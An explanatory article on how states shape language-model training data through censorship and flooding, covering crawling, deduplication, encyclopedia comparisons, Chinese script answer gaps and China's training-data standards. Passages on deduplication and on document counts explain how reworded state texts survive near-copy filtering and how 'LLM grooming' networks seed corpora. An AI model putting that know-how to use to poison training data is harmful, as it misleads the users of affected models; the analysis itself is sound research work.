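# Censorship and flooding: two ways states shape the text that language models learn from

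## How web text becomes training data, and how a state can remove it or multiply it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that now runs to trillions of words and comes mostly from the public web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that have had further training. Their answers about a war or a politician therefore depend in good part on what people have published on the subject, and governments have some control over that.

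A government can take text off the web or keep people from writing it. If that text is then missing from training data, the result is called passive censorship, whether or not the government had language models in mind. In active flooding, a government publishes so much that its own version takes up a larger share of what crawlers (programs that visit web pages and store copies) collect. Both practices are older than language models. Following one page from the web into training helps show how they affect a model, because some steps make censorship easier and others hinder flooding.

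### From the page to the archive

Suppose that in March 2024 a newspaper's website carries an article about a collapsed bridge, and that the article blames the transport ministry. (The bridge is fictional; the steps are not.)

Before web text can become training data, a crawler has to find it. Many corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month, free for anyone to download. A Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 found that at least 64% had trained on filtered versions of this archive. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, can't fetch everything, so it prioritises addresses close to the core of the web's network of links. It generally takes only a random subset of the pages on the sites it visits, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

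A site's owner can make its pages more likely to be crawled by providing a sitemap, a file that lists the site's addresses. The owner can also tell crawlers to stay out with robots.txt, a text file that specifies which paths each crawler may or may not fetch. Two lines are enough to exclude CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, from a whole site. CCBot follows these rules, but compliance is voluntary.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites did. Reputable news sites are therefore closing themselves to AI crawlers faster than misinformation sites are. The misinformation sites were not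 chosen for ties to any state, so the figures don't measure propaganda.

Paywalls probably have the same effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that state-owned outlets often don't have them, because they have avoided the financial troubles of the press in democracies. But paywalls don't always keep articles out of Common Crawl. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, explains that many news sites send the full article first and then run a script that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never runs the script, so it gets the article. Common Crawl replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), denying that it goes behind paywalls or logs in to any site. The two accounts of the mechanism are compatible, since CCBot can receive the full article without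 logging in.

The same quirk can also make CCBot store a page without its article, which happens on some sites that load their text by script. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found this on several pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media under other names.

Common Crawl does not edit a crawl's files after publishing them. It handles removal requests by filtering the addresses out of later crawls and hiding them in its public indexes. A censor's timing therefore matters a lot. If the ministry makes the newspaper delete the bridge article in April, a copy crawled in March stays in the archive, and developers can still use it years later. There is probably no copy if the article disappears within hours, before any crawler visits the page.

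### From the archive to the corpus

Curation is everything a developer does to choose, filter, deduplicate and weight archived text before training a model on it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full numbers for the curation of the models' web pages.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
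| After filters for spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the training mix | 3.15 billion |

A program first extracts the article's text from the page's code. Rules then discard pages from blocklisted spam and adult domains, very short and very long pages, and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases. Ordinary news articles and ordinary propaganda articles both pass these filters easily.

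A small classifier then predicts each page's language, and Olmo 3's pipeline drops everything that isn't English, so a Russian or Chinese article has to reach a model through some other corpus. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sorted the roughly 60% of Common Crawl text that an English filter had rejected into 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 474 of these have more than a thousand documents. In any of the others, a thousand new pages that passed filtering would make up at least half of that language's corpus, which is one reason to expect state publishing to have more effect in small languages than in English.

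Deduplication is the step that matters most for a flood. The simple version computes a fingerprint of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. This removed 67% of the pages remaining in Olmo 3's pipeline. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that the same operation on twelve years of English pages kept 22.4% of 184.9 billion documents. Much of this duplication is innocent, since crawlers often revisit the same page.

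Another method, MinHash, finds near-copies. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of words, computes a set of numbers from them and compares those numbers between documents. Penedo and colleagues use runs of five words and 14 groups of 8 numbers, and two documents match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group. If the documents have a proportion *s* of their word runs in common, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% when *s* is three quarters, 5% when it is a half and 0.2% when it is a third. So if a hundred websites reprint an official story under new headlines, roughly one copy remains. If the hundred versions are reworded until any two share at most a third of their word runs, most of them would remain, and language models have made that sort of rewording easy.

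Olmo 3's deduplication keeps only the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies. If a ministry only makes a newspaper soften two sentences of an article, the softened version is the newest near-copy and can replace the original in the corpus, even though the archive still holds both.

Other developers deduplicate less strictly. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) removes near-copies within each of 96 crawls but not across them, so a text can survive once per crawl. Penedo and colleagues instead deduplicate everything and then put some copies back, a step they call rehydration. They repeat a document up to 10 times if their quality filters reject few pages with a similar number of duplicates. The filters reject many of the most-copied pages, so those that remain appear only once. Under this scheme, a state would get more copies of a text into the training data by syndicating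 it moderately than by copying it on a massive scale.

A classifier then scores the remaining pages for quality. For Olmo 3, the developers trained it with collections of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples, and general web text as bad ones. The score measures how closely a page resembles the good examples, not whether it is true. The developers then discard low-scoring pages and repeat high-scoring ones. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% and include the top 5% seven times. They also sort pages into 24 topics and give science and software a much larger share than they have on the web, which leaves a smaller share for the other topics combined.

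### From the corpus to the model, and the shortcut around it

Pretraining slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, with every passage so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. The bridge article has only a small effect on them, alongside the effects of all the other text about bridges and ministries. Many developers add a shorter round of training on higher-quality text. In Olmo 3, this round has 100 billion tokens (word pieces), compared with 5.9 trillion in the main round. In post-training, developers then use example answers, comparisons between answers and rewards to shape how the model responds, including what it refuses. As a result, a model can refuse to discuss the collapse even if it learned about it earlier in training.

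Web text reaches models slowly. The web pages used to train Olmo 3 stop at 31 December 2024, about a year before the report on the models appeared. An article from January 2025 could only enter the training data of a later model, however many websites carried it.

Web text can also reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval, which is separate from training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and the system gives the model the text of the pages it finds. A new article can show up in answers within hours, and a deleted one can drop out about as fast. The developer can also immediately block a domain. For text already absorbed into the model's parameters, DFRLab sees no fix except a full and very expensive retrain. That is slightly too strong, because post-training can change what a model says without a retrain. But Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers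 can't easily remove the effect of particular training texts without damaging the model. So when a chatbot repeats a government's line, it matters a lot in practice whether it searched the web first.

### Fear, friction and flooding

The contrast between removing text and drowning it out goes back to the political scientist Margaret E. Roberts. Her Harvard dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), and her book *Censored* (2018) describe three ways the Chinese government controls information online. Fear is the threat of punishment for writing or reading something. Friction makes information harder to reach, through blocked sites, slow connections or deleted posts. Flooding makes competing information easier to find, through newspaper stories the party coordinates and comments it pays for.

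Roberts argues that fear is the least useful of these for controlling the general public, because people who notice censorship get curious or angry. Friction mostly goes unnoticed. When China began throttling Google's services in 2010, many of the young users she interviewed didn't know that the government was slowing the connection. They switched to other services, and Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter to 3% in three years. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, she explained that people are impatient, so small differences in ease of access change what they read.

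But her subject was human readers, and the categories don't all apply to training data in the same way. A crawler doesn't give up out of impatience, as a reader might. The Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, makes those sites hard for Chinese readers to reach but doesn't stop an American crawler from copying them. Deletion affects both readers and crawlers, and so does fear, because a post that nobody dared to write is missing from every corpus. Blocking also affects training data indirectly, because people write less on platforms they can't easily reach. *Censored* reports that in 2014 about 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong posted on Twitter on a given day, compared with 0.2% in mainland China, where the government blocked it.

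Flooding also works differently on training data. Much of the flooding Roberts describes is distraction, in which paid commenters post irrelevant material to keep a debate from starting. Such posts don't change the balance of favourable and critical texts about the bridge, so a state that wants to shift that balance by flooding has to publish about the bridge itself.

Waight and colleagues, Roberts among them, call coordination and censorship the "twin powers" of the state over training data, but they believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Chinese officials script news for newspaper readers, and models pick it up as a by-product. By contrast, DFRLab judges that the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites, is almost certainly meant to shape what models say. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls flooding with that aim LLM grooming. You can't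 tell from a corpus alone whether the influence was intended, since scripted news and groomed text both arrive as pages with a state's phrasing in them. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a site's design or a lack of human visitors. A by-product can affect a model as much as a deliberate campaign does.

### How much a state must delete or add

A small sum shows how the two strategies compare. The numbers are an illustration. Let a topic have 100 state-favoured documents and 900 critical ones, so that the state's share is 10%. With *S* favoured documents, *C* critical ones and a target share *t*, the state must

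- delete *C* − *S*(1 − *t*)/*t* critical documents, or
- add *tC*/(1 − *t*) − *S* favoured ones.

| Target share | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 800 |
| 90% | about 889 | 8,000 |
| 99% | about 899 | 89,000 |

Flooding and deletion require changing the same number of documents only at an even split. Below that, flooding requires fewer changes: a 20% share takes 125 additions or 500 deletions. Above it, the number of additions needed rises very fast, while deletion can never require more than 900 removals, the total number of critical documents. The state can also combine the two. If it first deletes half of the critical documents, it needs 3,950 additions instead of 8,000 to reach a 90% share. At that share, deletion alone leaves about 111 documents on the topic, while flooding alone leaves 9,000.

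On this calculation alone, deletion looks like the better option for a state that wants more than half of the text on a topic, but it requires power over the publisher, which a state usually has only at home. Adding text needs nobody's permission. Cyberattacks are one partial way around the limit on deletion. Tech Policy Press' *how cyberattacks became a censorship tool* describes attacks that overload news websites with traffic, which work against exiled media in any country, and, following Roberts, classes them as friction. Such an attack keeps readers away while it lasts, but it would keep an article out of a corpus only if the site were down whenever a crawler visited.

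The calculation also leaves out curation. If the 8,000 additions are copies of a single text, exact deduplication leaves one of them, and the state's share is 101 in 1,001, roughly where it started. Quality weighting can matter even more. In an extreme case, all 100 favoured documents are in a tier that the developer repeats seven times, while the critical ones appear once each. The state's share then rises from 10% to 44% without any documents being added or deleted. The weighting could equally favour the critical documents, in which case the state's share would fall below 2%.

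### Is it there, did a model learn it, did answers change?

A claim that a state has influenced a model involves three separate questions: whether the text is in the corpus or missing from it, whether a model learned it, and whether the model's answers changed. A share of documents addresses only the first question, so it can't be read as a share of answers.

Researchers can search open corpora to determine whether they contain added text, although this only hints at what is in the closed corpora behind commercial models. Missing text is harder to detect because nobody can search for a page without knowing that it once existed or should have. Researchers therefore need an outside copy or an uncensored source for comparison.

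Researchers test whether a model learned a text with a memorisation probe, in which they give the model the opening and check whether it completes the rest word for word. DFRLab tried this on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training. The model reproduced almost verbatim an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It did not do the same for articles from a site in Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Clearly, a text's presence in the archive is not enough for a model to reproduce it. However, the failed probe is weaker evidence than the successful one, because a model can learn a claim without learning the wording.

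People usually want to know whether the text changed a model's answers, and the cleanest test is continued pretraining. Researchers train an existing model further on the text and ask it the same questions before and after. They can't run this test on a closed commercial model's original training, so they compare its outputs, for instance between languages, and infer the cause. Waight and colleagues combine all of these methods across six studies, one searching a corpus, one probing for memorised phrases and four examining answers, and they acknowledge that no single piece of evidence is decisive. The cause is even harder to infer with censorship, because an evasive answer about a censored topic may come from text missing from the corpus or from post-training that taught the model to refuse, and a user who sees only the answer often can't tell which.

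## Text removed before crawling: censored encyclopedias in China and Russia

To measure what censorship has kept out of training data, researchers need a counterfactual corpus, meaning text that approximates what people would have published without the censor. Encyclopedias are a good place to look for one because they divide their text by subject. If a small encyclopedia has an article on a dissident and a much larger one in the same language doesn't, the gap is easy to see, but its cause is harder to determine.

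China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off from its early years and has blocked all of it since May 2015. Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia owned by the search company Baidu, operates inside China. Its editors register under their real names, and reviewers check every edit before it appears, as Yang and Roberts explain in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). Articles on sensitive subjects, such as national leaders or the military, can cite only government media. Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese-language Wikipedia, according to Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), so it is more tempting to a developer who wants a lot of Chinese text.

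### What a missing article proves

In Citizen Lab's *Who's the Boss?* (2013), Jason Ng took 5,143 keywords, some sensitive and some merely popular, and looked for matching articles on Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and Hudong, another mainland encyclopedia. His script found a match for about 70% of them on each of the mainland sites. It found no match on either site for Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, or Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy, but it also found none for *Iron Man 3* or gas giant planets. Ng suspected that *500 Days of Summer* had no match only because his keyword was the film's Taiwanese or Hong Kong title.

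Ng also found that Wikipedia's article on the artist Ai Weiwei ran to over 20,000 characters and Baidu Baike's to 2,000, although Baidu Baike's articles in the sample were longer on average. He acknowledged that people outside the mainland might be more interested in Ai. Where an article is missing for political reasons, the government, the company or the volunteer editors could be responsible, but the text is missing from training data whoever is to blame.

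Gaps can also appear without any state interfering, when two groups of volunteers write different things. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026) paired Bavarian Wikipedia articles with the German articles on the same subjects and found facts in the Bavarian ones that the German ones lacked. Language models had trouble recalling those facts. The study kept only pairs in which the Bavarian article was longer, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. Encyclopedias also reject text for reasons other than censorship. *How do Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia filter contribution?* (2013) found that political censorship was more prominent on Baidu Baike, while Chinese Wikipedia's filtering had more to do with doubtful copyright.

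One way to rule out lack of interest as the reason an article is missing is to try to create it. When Yang and Roberts tried to create Baidu Baike articles for "June Fourth Movement" and for Wu'erkaixi, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the site automatically returned an error. These errors are much better evidence of censorship than the missing articles alone.

### Word associations learned from each encyclopedia

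Yang and Roberts wanted to know whether the difference between the encyclopedias carries over into software. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case) computed from the words that tend to occur near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. At the time, developers often built other language software on ready-made embeddings. Another team had already used the same algorithm to train separate embeddings on Baidu Baike, Chinese-language Wikipedia and seventy years of the *People's Daily*, the government's newspaper.

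Yang and Roberts chose ten categories of words. They expected Baidu Baike to be less favourable than Wikipedia to freedom, democracy, elections, collective action (such as protests) and people the Communist Party denounces, among them the Dalai Lama and the dissident Liu Xiaobo. They expected it to be more favourable to social control, surveillance, the Party, events in its history and the leaders it praises.

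Each word *t* gets a score:

*s*(*t*) = (mean similarity of *t* to a set of positive words) − (mean similarity of *t* to a set of negative words)

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The effect size is the average score in Baidu Baike minus the average score in Wikipedia, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Yang and Roberts calculated the effect size once with words from Party propaganda, such as "stability" and "prosperity" against "chaos" and "decline", and once with a general dictionary of positive and negative Chinese words. In the table, a negative number means Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia, and a dagger (†) marks a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less.

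| Category | Propaganda words | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62† | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50† | −0.56† |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33† |
| Collective action | −0.66† | −0.09 |
| Denounced figures | −0.91† | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70† | 0.68† |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73† |
| Communist Party | 1.05† | 1.39† |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27† |
| Praised leaders | 0.59† | 1.17† |

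Eighteen of the twenty effects have the expected sign, and fourteen of those are statistically significant. The *People's Daily* differed from Wikipedia by similar amounts. Since a newspaper is a very different kind of text from an encyclopedia, this makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of how Baidu Baike's articles are written. But the comparison doesn't separate censorship from ordinary differences of opinion between mainland writers and Wikipedia's writers, many of whom live in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

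Unusually, the result for denounced figures is strongly negative on one set of words and positive on the other. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike has too little text about these people for the embeddings to pick up stable associations. They counted the pages linking to 18 of them, and Wikipedia had more for two thirds, despite being 16 times smaller at the time. Removing text about a dissident may therefore leave software with little information about him, rather than with negative associations. The method can't measure complete absence, because a word has to occur in both corpora to get two scores, so Yang and Roberts had to drop six words.

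The researchers then tested the embeddings by using them to label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained three kinds of classifier on about 5,000 general headlines that people had labelled, and tested them on over 12,000 headlines containing the political words. Each classifier had a Baidu Baike version and a Wikipedia version, which differed only in their embeddings. Overall accuracy was similar, with the best classifier, a small neural network, getting 82.8% right with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, but the two versions made different mistakes. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, all three classifiers rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively and headlines about praised leaders more positively. In one headline, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. One Baidu Baike classifier labelled it negative,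 while the Wikipedia version and the human labellers labelled it positive.

These differences are less robust than those in the table. The estimated difference for freedom falls from 0.13 in the simplest classifier to 0.04 in the neural network. When Yang and Roberts included neutral headlines, which they had left out of the main analysis, the neural network's differences on freedom, democracy, elections and collective action were no longer significant. The difference on praised leaders persisted in every analysis. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed any of these differences, because the two versions of each classifier were about equally accurate overall.

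Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias. They consider Wikipedia the closest approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike, but censorship has affected Wikipedia too. They cite an estimate that the 2015 block reduced its page views by about 3 million a day, and a study which found that even users outside China contributed less after a block in 2005. Most of the mainland writers who might have argued with the Taiwanese ones are absent. If China lifted every restriction, the resulting encyclopedia would probably differ from both.

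The experiment also predates ChatGPT. Each set of embeddings came from a single corpus, whereas a current model can learn from both encyclopedias and much other text, and then goes through post-training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a censored corpus can bias software built on it, but it doesn't show how large the bias is in a chatbot. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Yang and Roberts extended the argument to AI developed in democracies, which takes in data that censorship and propaganda have made more uniform. They added that text also flows from democracies to authoritarian states, where it is useful for building AI for repression.

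### Comparing the two Chinese scripts

Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of most commercial chatbots, so Ahmed and Knockel, in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024), proposed a test that needs only the chatbots' answers. People in mainland China mostly write Chinese in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but the characters have different computer codes, so a model receives different input. If more of the Simplified text than of the Traditional text it learned from had passed through censorship, its Simplified answers should be closer to the official line. A comparison between Chinese and English would be harder to interpret, because translation changes the question.

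Ahmed and Knockel also searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from all but one, the government of Macao's site. The archive therefore contains text from censored sites, but the search doesn't show how much of that text any model learned from or what the sites left out.

A year later, the full study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025), tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It left out Chinese models, which often have refusals built in. The researchers asked each model to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including 582 keywords censored in China and 500 political prisoners, ten times each in Simplified and Traditional characters. They also asked about 491 ordinary nouns as a control. In one case, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority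 when asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, but described camps, surveillance and genocide when asked in Traditional characters.

They compared the answers on four measures: how often the models refused, how opinionated they were, whether a classifier judged the answers closer to censored text, and how strongly the answers linked the subjects with positive and negative adjectives. The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant result when prompted in Chinese.

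| Measure | Sensitive subjects | Ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 |
| Opinionated answers | 4 | 2 |
| Similarity to censored text | 4 | 2 |
| Links to adjectives | 3 | 3 |

Ahmed and colleagues overstate their evidence by calling it conclusive. Refusals account for most of the contrast between the two columns, and the researchers counted a significant difference in either direction as evidence of bias. The models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified ones (7,850), and sexual subjects were the largest category, so the refusals probably have more to do with safety training than with Chinese censorship. The other three measures combined gave 11 significant results for sensitive subjects and 7 for ordinary nouns. The study also used more than twice as many sensitive subjects as nouns, which makes it easier for a small difference to reach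 significance for the sensitive subjects.

The most convincing results come from the classifier, which Ahmed and colleagues trained to tell Baidu Baike from Chinese-language Wikipedia. It could have learned non-political differences between the two encyclopedias, but it also correctly classified 91% of news articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. For GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, it rated Simplified answers as closer to censored text on sensitive subjects but not on ordinary nouns. For the two Claude models, it instead classified a substantial share of the Traditional answers as censored and almost none of the Simplified ones.

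Other studies have found a gap in the same direction. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini-high produced answers labelled as Chinese propaganda 4.8% of the time in Simplified characters and 1.6% in Traditional ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 6.8% and 2.4% of the time. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that a gap in answers about Taiwan's sovereignty persisted in models modified to stop refusing.

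A gap between scripts is therefore probably real in several models, but it doesn't measure how much text is missing. The answers would look the same whether critical text in Simplified characters was missing or was all there but heavily outnumbered by official text. The gap could also have causes unrelated to the mainland. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western models do worse on questions about Taiwan in Chinese than in English, and it suggests that Taiwan's strict copyright law keeps some Taiwanese text out of training data.

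### Russia's edited copy of Wikipedia

In March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about its armed forces, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. It also introduced penalties for "discrediting" them. The media regulator had already told news outlets to rely on official sources and not to call the war a war or an invasion. A journalist in Russia who reports civilian deaths that the defence ministry denies can go to prison, and keeping an old article of that kind online is also risky. People outside Russia can still publish such reports in Russian, so the laws reduce criticism on the Russian-language web but don't eliminate it.

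Ruwiki, an online encyclopedia launched in June 2023, shows unusually directly how text changes when editors adapt it to Russian law. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, used to direct Wikimedia Russia, an organisation that supports Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors started with a copy of Russian Wikipedia and then changed the copy. Because the two encyclopedias began with the same articles by the same authors, comparing them avoids the main problem with the Chinese comparison.

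Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared 1,925,452 articles, using data from May to September 2023. For each article that Ruwiki had edited, they compared its current text with the last version it shared with Wikipedia, so that later edits on Wikipedia didn't count as changes by Ruwiki.

Trokhymovych and colleagues found that 97.3% of the articles were plain copies. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 (1.75%), and in nearly half of those they changed only things like formatting, references or tags. Another 17,745 (0.92%) were unavailable. The changes were concentrated in a few subjects. Ruwiki altered 77.5% of the articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia. About 44% of the edits concerned the war: 24% reassigned occupied territory from Ukraine to Russia, 11% changed terminology, for instance by removing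 "invasion" and "war", and 8% adjusted descriptions of sanctions. Much of the rest was routine, such as updated metadata, legal labels on articles about medicines and age warnings. The researchers sorted the edits with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and also used it to check the sorting, so these percentages are approximate.

The altered articles attracted 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, far out of proportion to their number. Page views don't affect how often a model is trained on an article, but they are a rough guide to what people will ask a chatbot about. A corpus-wide figure like 1.75% can therefore make this kind of censorship look much less important than it is.

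The evidence from Ruwiki is mostly of altered text, and less of removal. The study couldn't determine whether the unavailable articles were deleted or just inaccessible, and a remarkably large share of them had links to the United States, which doesn't look like an effect of the war laws. The study also didn't cover articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch. It didn't match individual edits to particular laws, so the 2022 laws are a likely but undemonstrated explanation for the changes in wording.

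The original articles are still on Wikipedia, but Ruwiki could displace them in a training corpus. Deduplication that keeps only the newest near-copy, as Olmo 3's does for English, might discard Wikipedia's version and keep Ruwiki's. Ruwiki could also influence models more directly, since Trokhymovych and colleagues report that Medeyko has announced plans to train language models on it.

### Text that nobody wrote

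All of these comparisons require an original text. Deleted posts can survive in an archive, and Ruwiki's originals are still online. But if a platform blocks a post before publication, no crawler can copy it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin have adopted automated systems that shift censorship from deleting posts after publication to suppressing them in advance. Self-censorship leaves no text to block, as when a journalist in Moscow decides that an article isn't worth the risk.

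Researchers can sometimes estimate how much text is missing, as in the study of the 2005 Wikipedia block. Users outside China could write as freely as before, but they had lost much of their audience, and they wrote less. Comparing contributions before and after the block shows roughly how many edits were never made, but not what they would have contained.

Another approach is to look for damage in software trained on censored text. Yang studied AI systems that learn to censor Chinese text and found that they became less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). When people avoid writing forbidden things, the system has few examples of what it should catch. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*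 (2023), adding more censored data didn't solve the problem, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter did. This suggests that the censored data lacked particular kinds of content and wasn't just too small.

Twitter could fill that gap because people elsewhere were discussing the same subjects in Chinese. Exiles and foreigners will always supply some text for comparison on subjects like democracy or the 1989 protests. Omissions about local events are much harder to detect. If a bridge collapses in a remote town and the only witnesses are too frightened to write about it, no other corpus will contain the story, and researchers can't know that an article is missing.

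## China's training-data rules, and telling missing text from trained refusal

A state that regulates AI developers can keep text out of a training corpus even if the text is still on the web. Other governments, including the American one, also pressure developers over their models' politics, but China has written detailed rules for training data. The same rules cover model output. So when a Chinese chatbot doesn't answer questions about an event, its training data may have lacked text about the event, or its developer may have trained it not to answer.

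### The measures and the standards

China's basic regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not research or systems the public can't use. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 7, on training data, is much milder. It requires developers to use lawful sources, respect copyright and privacy, and try to increase the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". A draft from April 2023 would have made developers responsible for the legitimacy of their pretraining sources, but the final version dropped that wording, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Developers must still explain their sources to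 inspectors who ask.

In 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. It groups eight of them as violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography and "false and harmful information". Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters like copyright, privacy and unreliable answers.

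Its successor is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued in 2025 by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. It keeps the 31 risks and most of the numbers from the earlier document.

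| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Illegal and unhealthy content in a source | At most 5% |
| Training data passing a manual check of 4,000 items | At least 96% |
| Training data passing an automated check of a tenth of it | At least 98% |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates |
| Test questions about the 31 risks | At least 2,000, with at least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with at least 95% refused |
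| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, with at most 5% refused |

Suppose a developer wants to collect the website of a Hong Kong newspaper. The developer first checks a random sample of its pages, either by hand or using keywords or a classifier. If more than 5% contain illegal or unhealthy information, the developer may not collect any of the site. Otherwise the developer collects the pages, checks a sample of them against the same limit, and then filters everything that remains.

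Under the 5% limit, a newspaper with offending content on 6% of its pages loses all of them, including unrelated coverage such as sports. At 4%, it would lose only the offending pages. The rule therefore excludes far more of a critical outlet's text than the criticism itself. But the standard counts a whole open dataset as one source. On a literal reading, a newspaper that would fail by itself could enter the training data as part of a large dataset that passes, and only the filters could then remove its text.

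Checking a random sample of documents can't remove a particular event from a corpus. If one document in a million mentions the 1989 Tiananmen protests, a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.4% chance of including one. Keyword lists and classifiers can remove such documents because developers run them over all the text. A crude keyword filter would also delete official accounts of the event, so a model trained on the remaining text would learn little about it instead of learning the government's version.

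A 98% pass rate also allows 20 million failures in a corpus of a billion documents, although that total covers all 31 risks, not only the political ones. A model can therefore meet the standard even if it was trained on a good deal of text about forbidden subjects.

A company also cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A compliant model has to discuss these topics without producing content on the list of risks, so it may give an approved answer instead of showing ignorance or refusing.

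### What is in force

The 2023 measures still apply, and the national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, not a law. But in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft, Bit Wise expected that it might become binding in practice, because developers need to show compliance to get a licence. The 5% limit is in the main text of the final version, while the sizes of the keyword list and question banks are in an appendix of reference methods.

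TC260-003 barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, apparently regardless of its content. The data section of the new standard has no such clause. It requires developers to combine domestic and foreign data "reasonably", without giving a ratio, and counts Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign. On paper, a blocked foreign newspaper now seems to face the same 5% test as any other source, though other laws may still keep it out of training data.

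A companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft. In a note to the translation, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the editors observe that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. They had not found a public copy of the final text.

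The newest binding rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI companions, services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the training data must comply with socialist core values. That goes further than the 2023 measures, which require those values in how the service is provided and used. But the new rules exclude question answering and work assistants, so they don't apply to an ordinary chatbot unless it also offers companionship.

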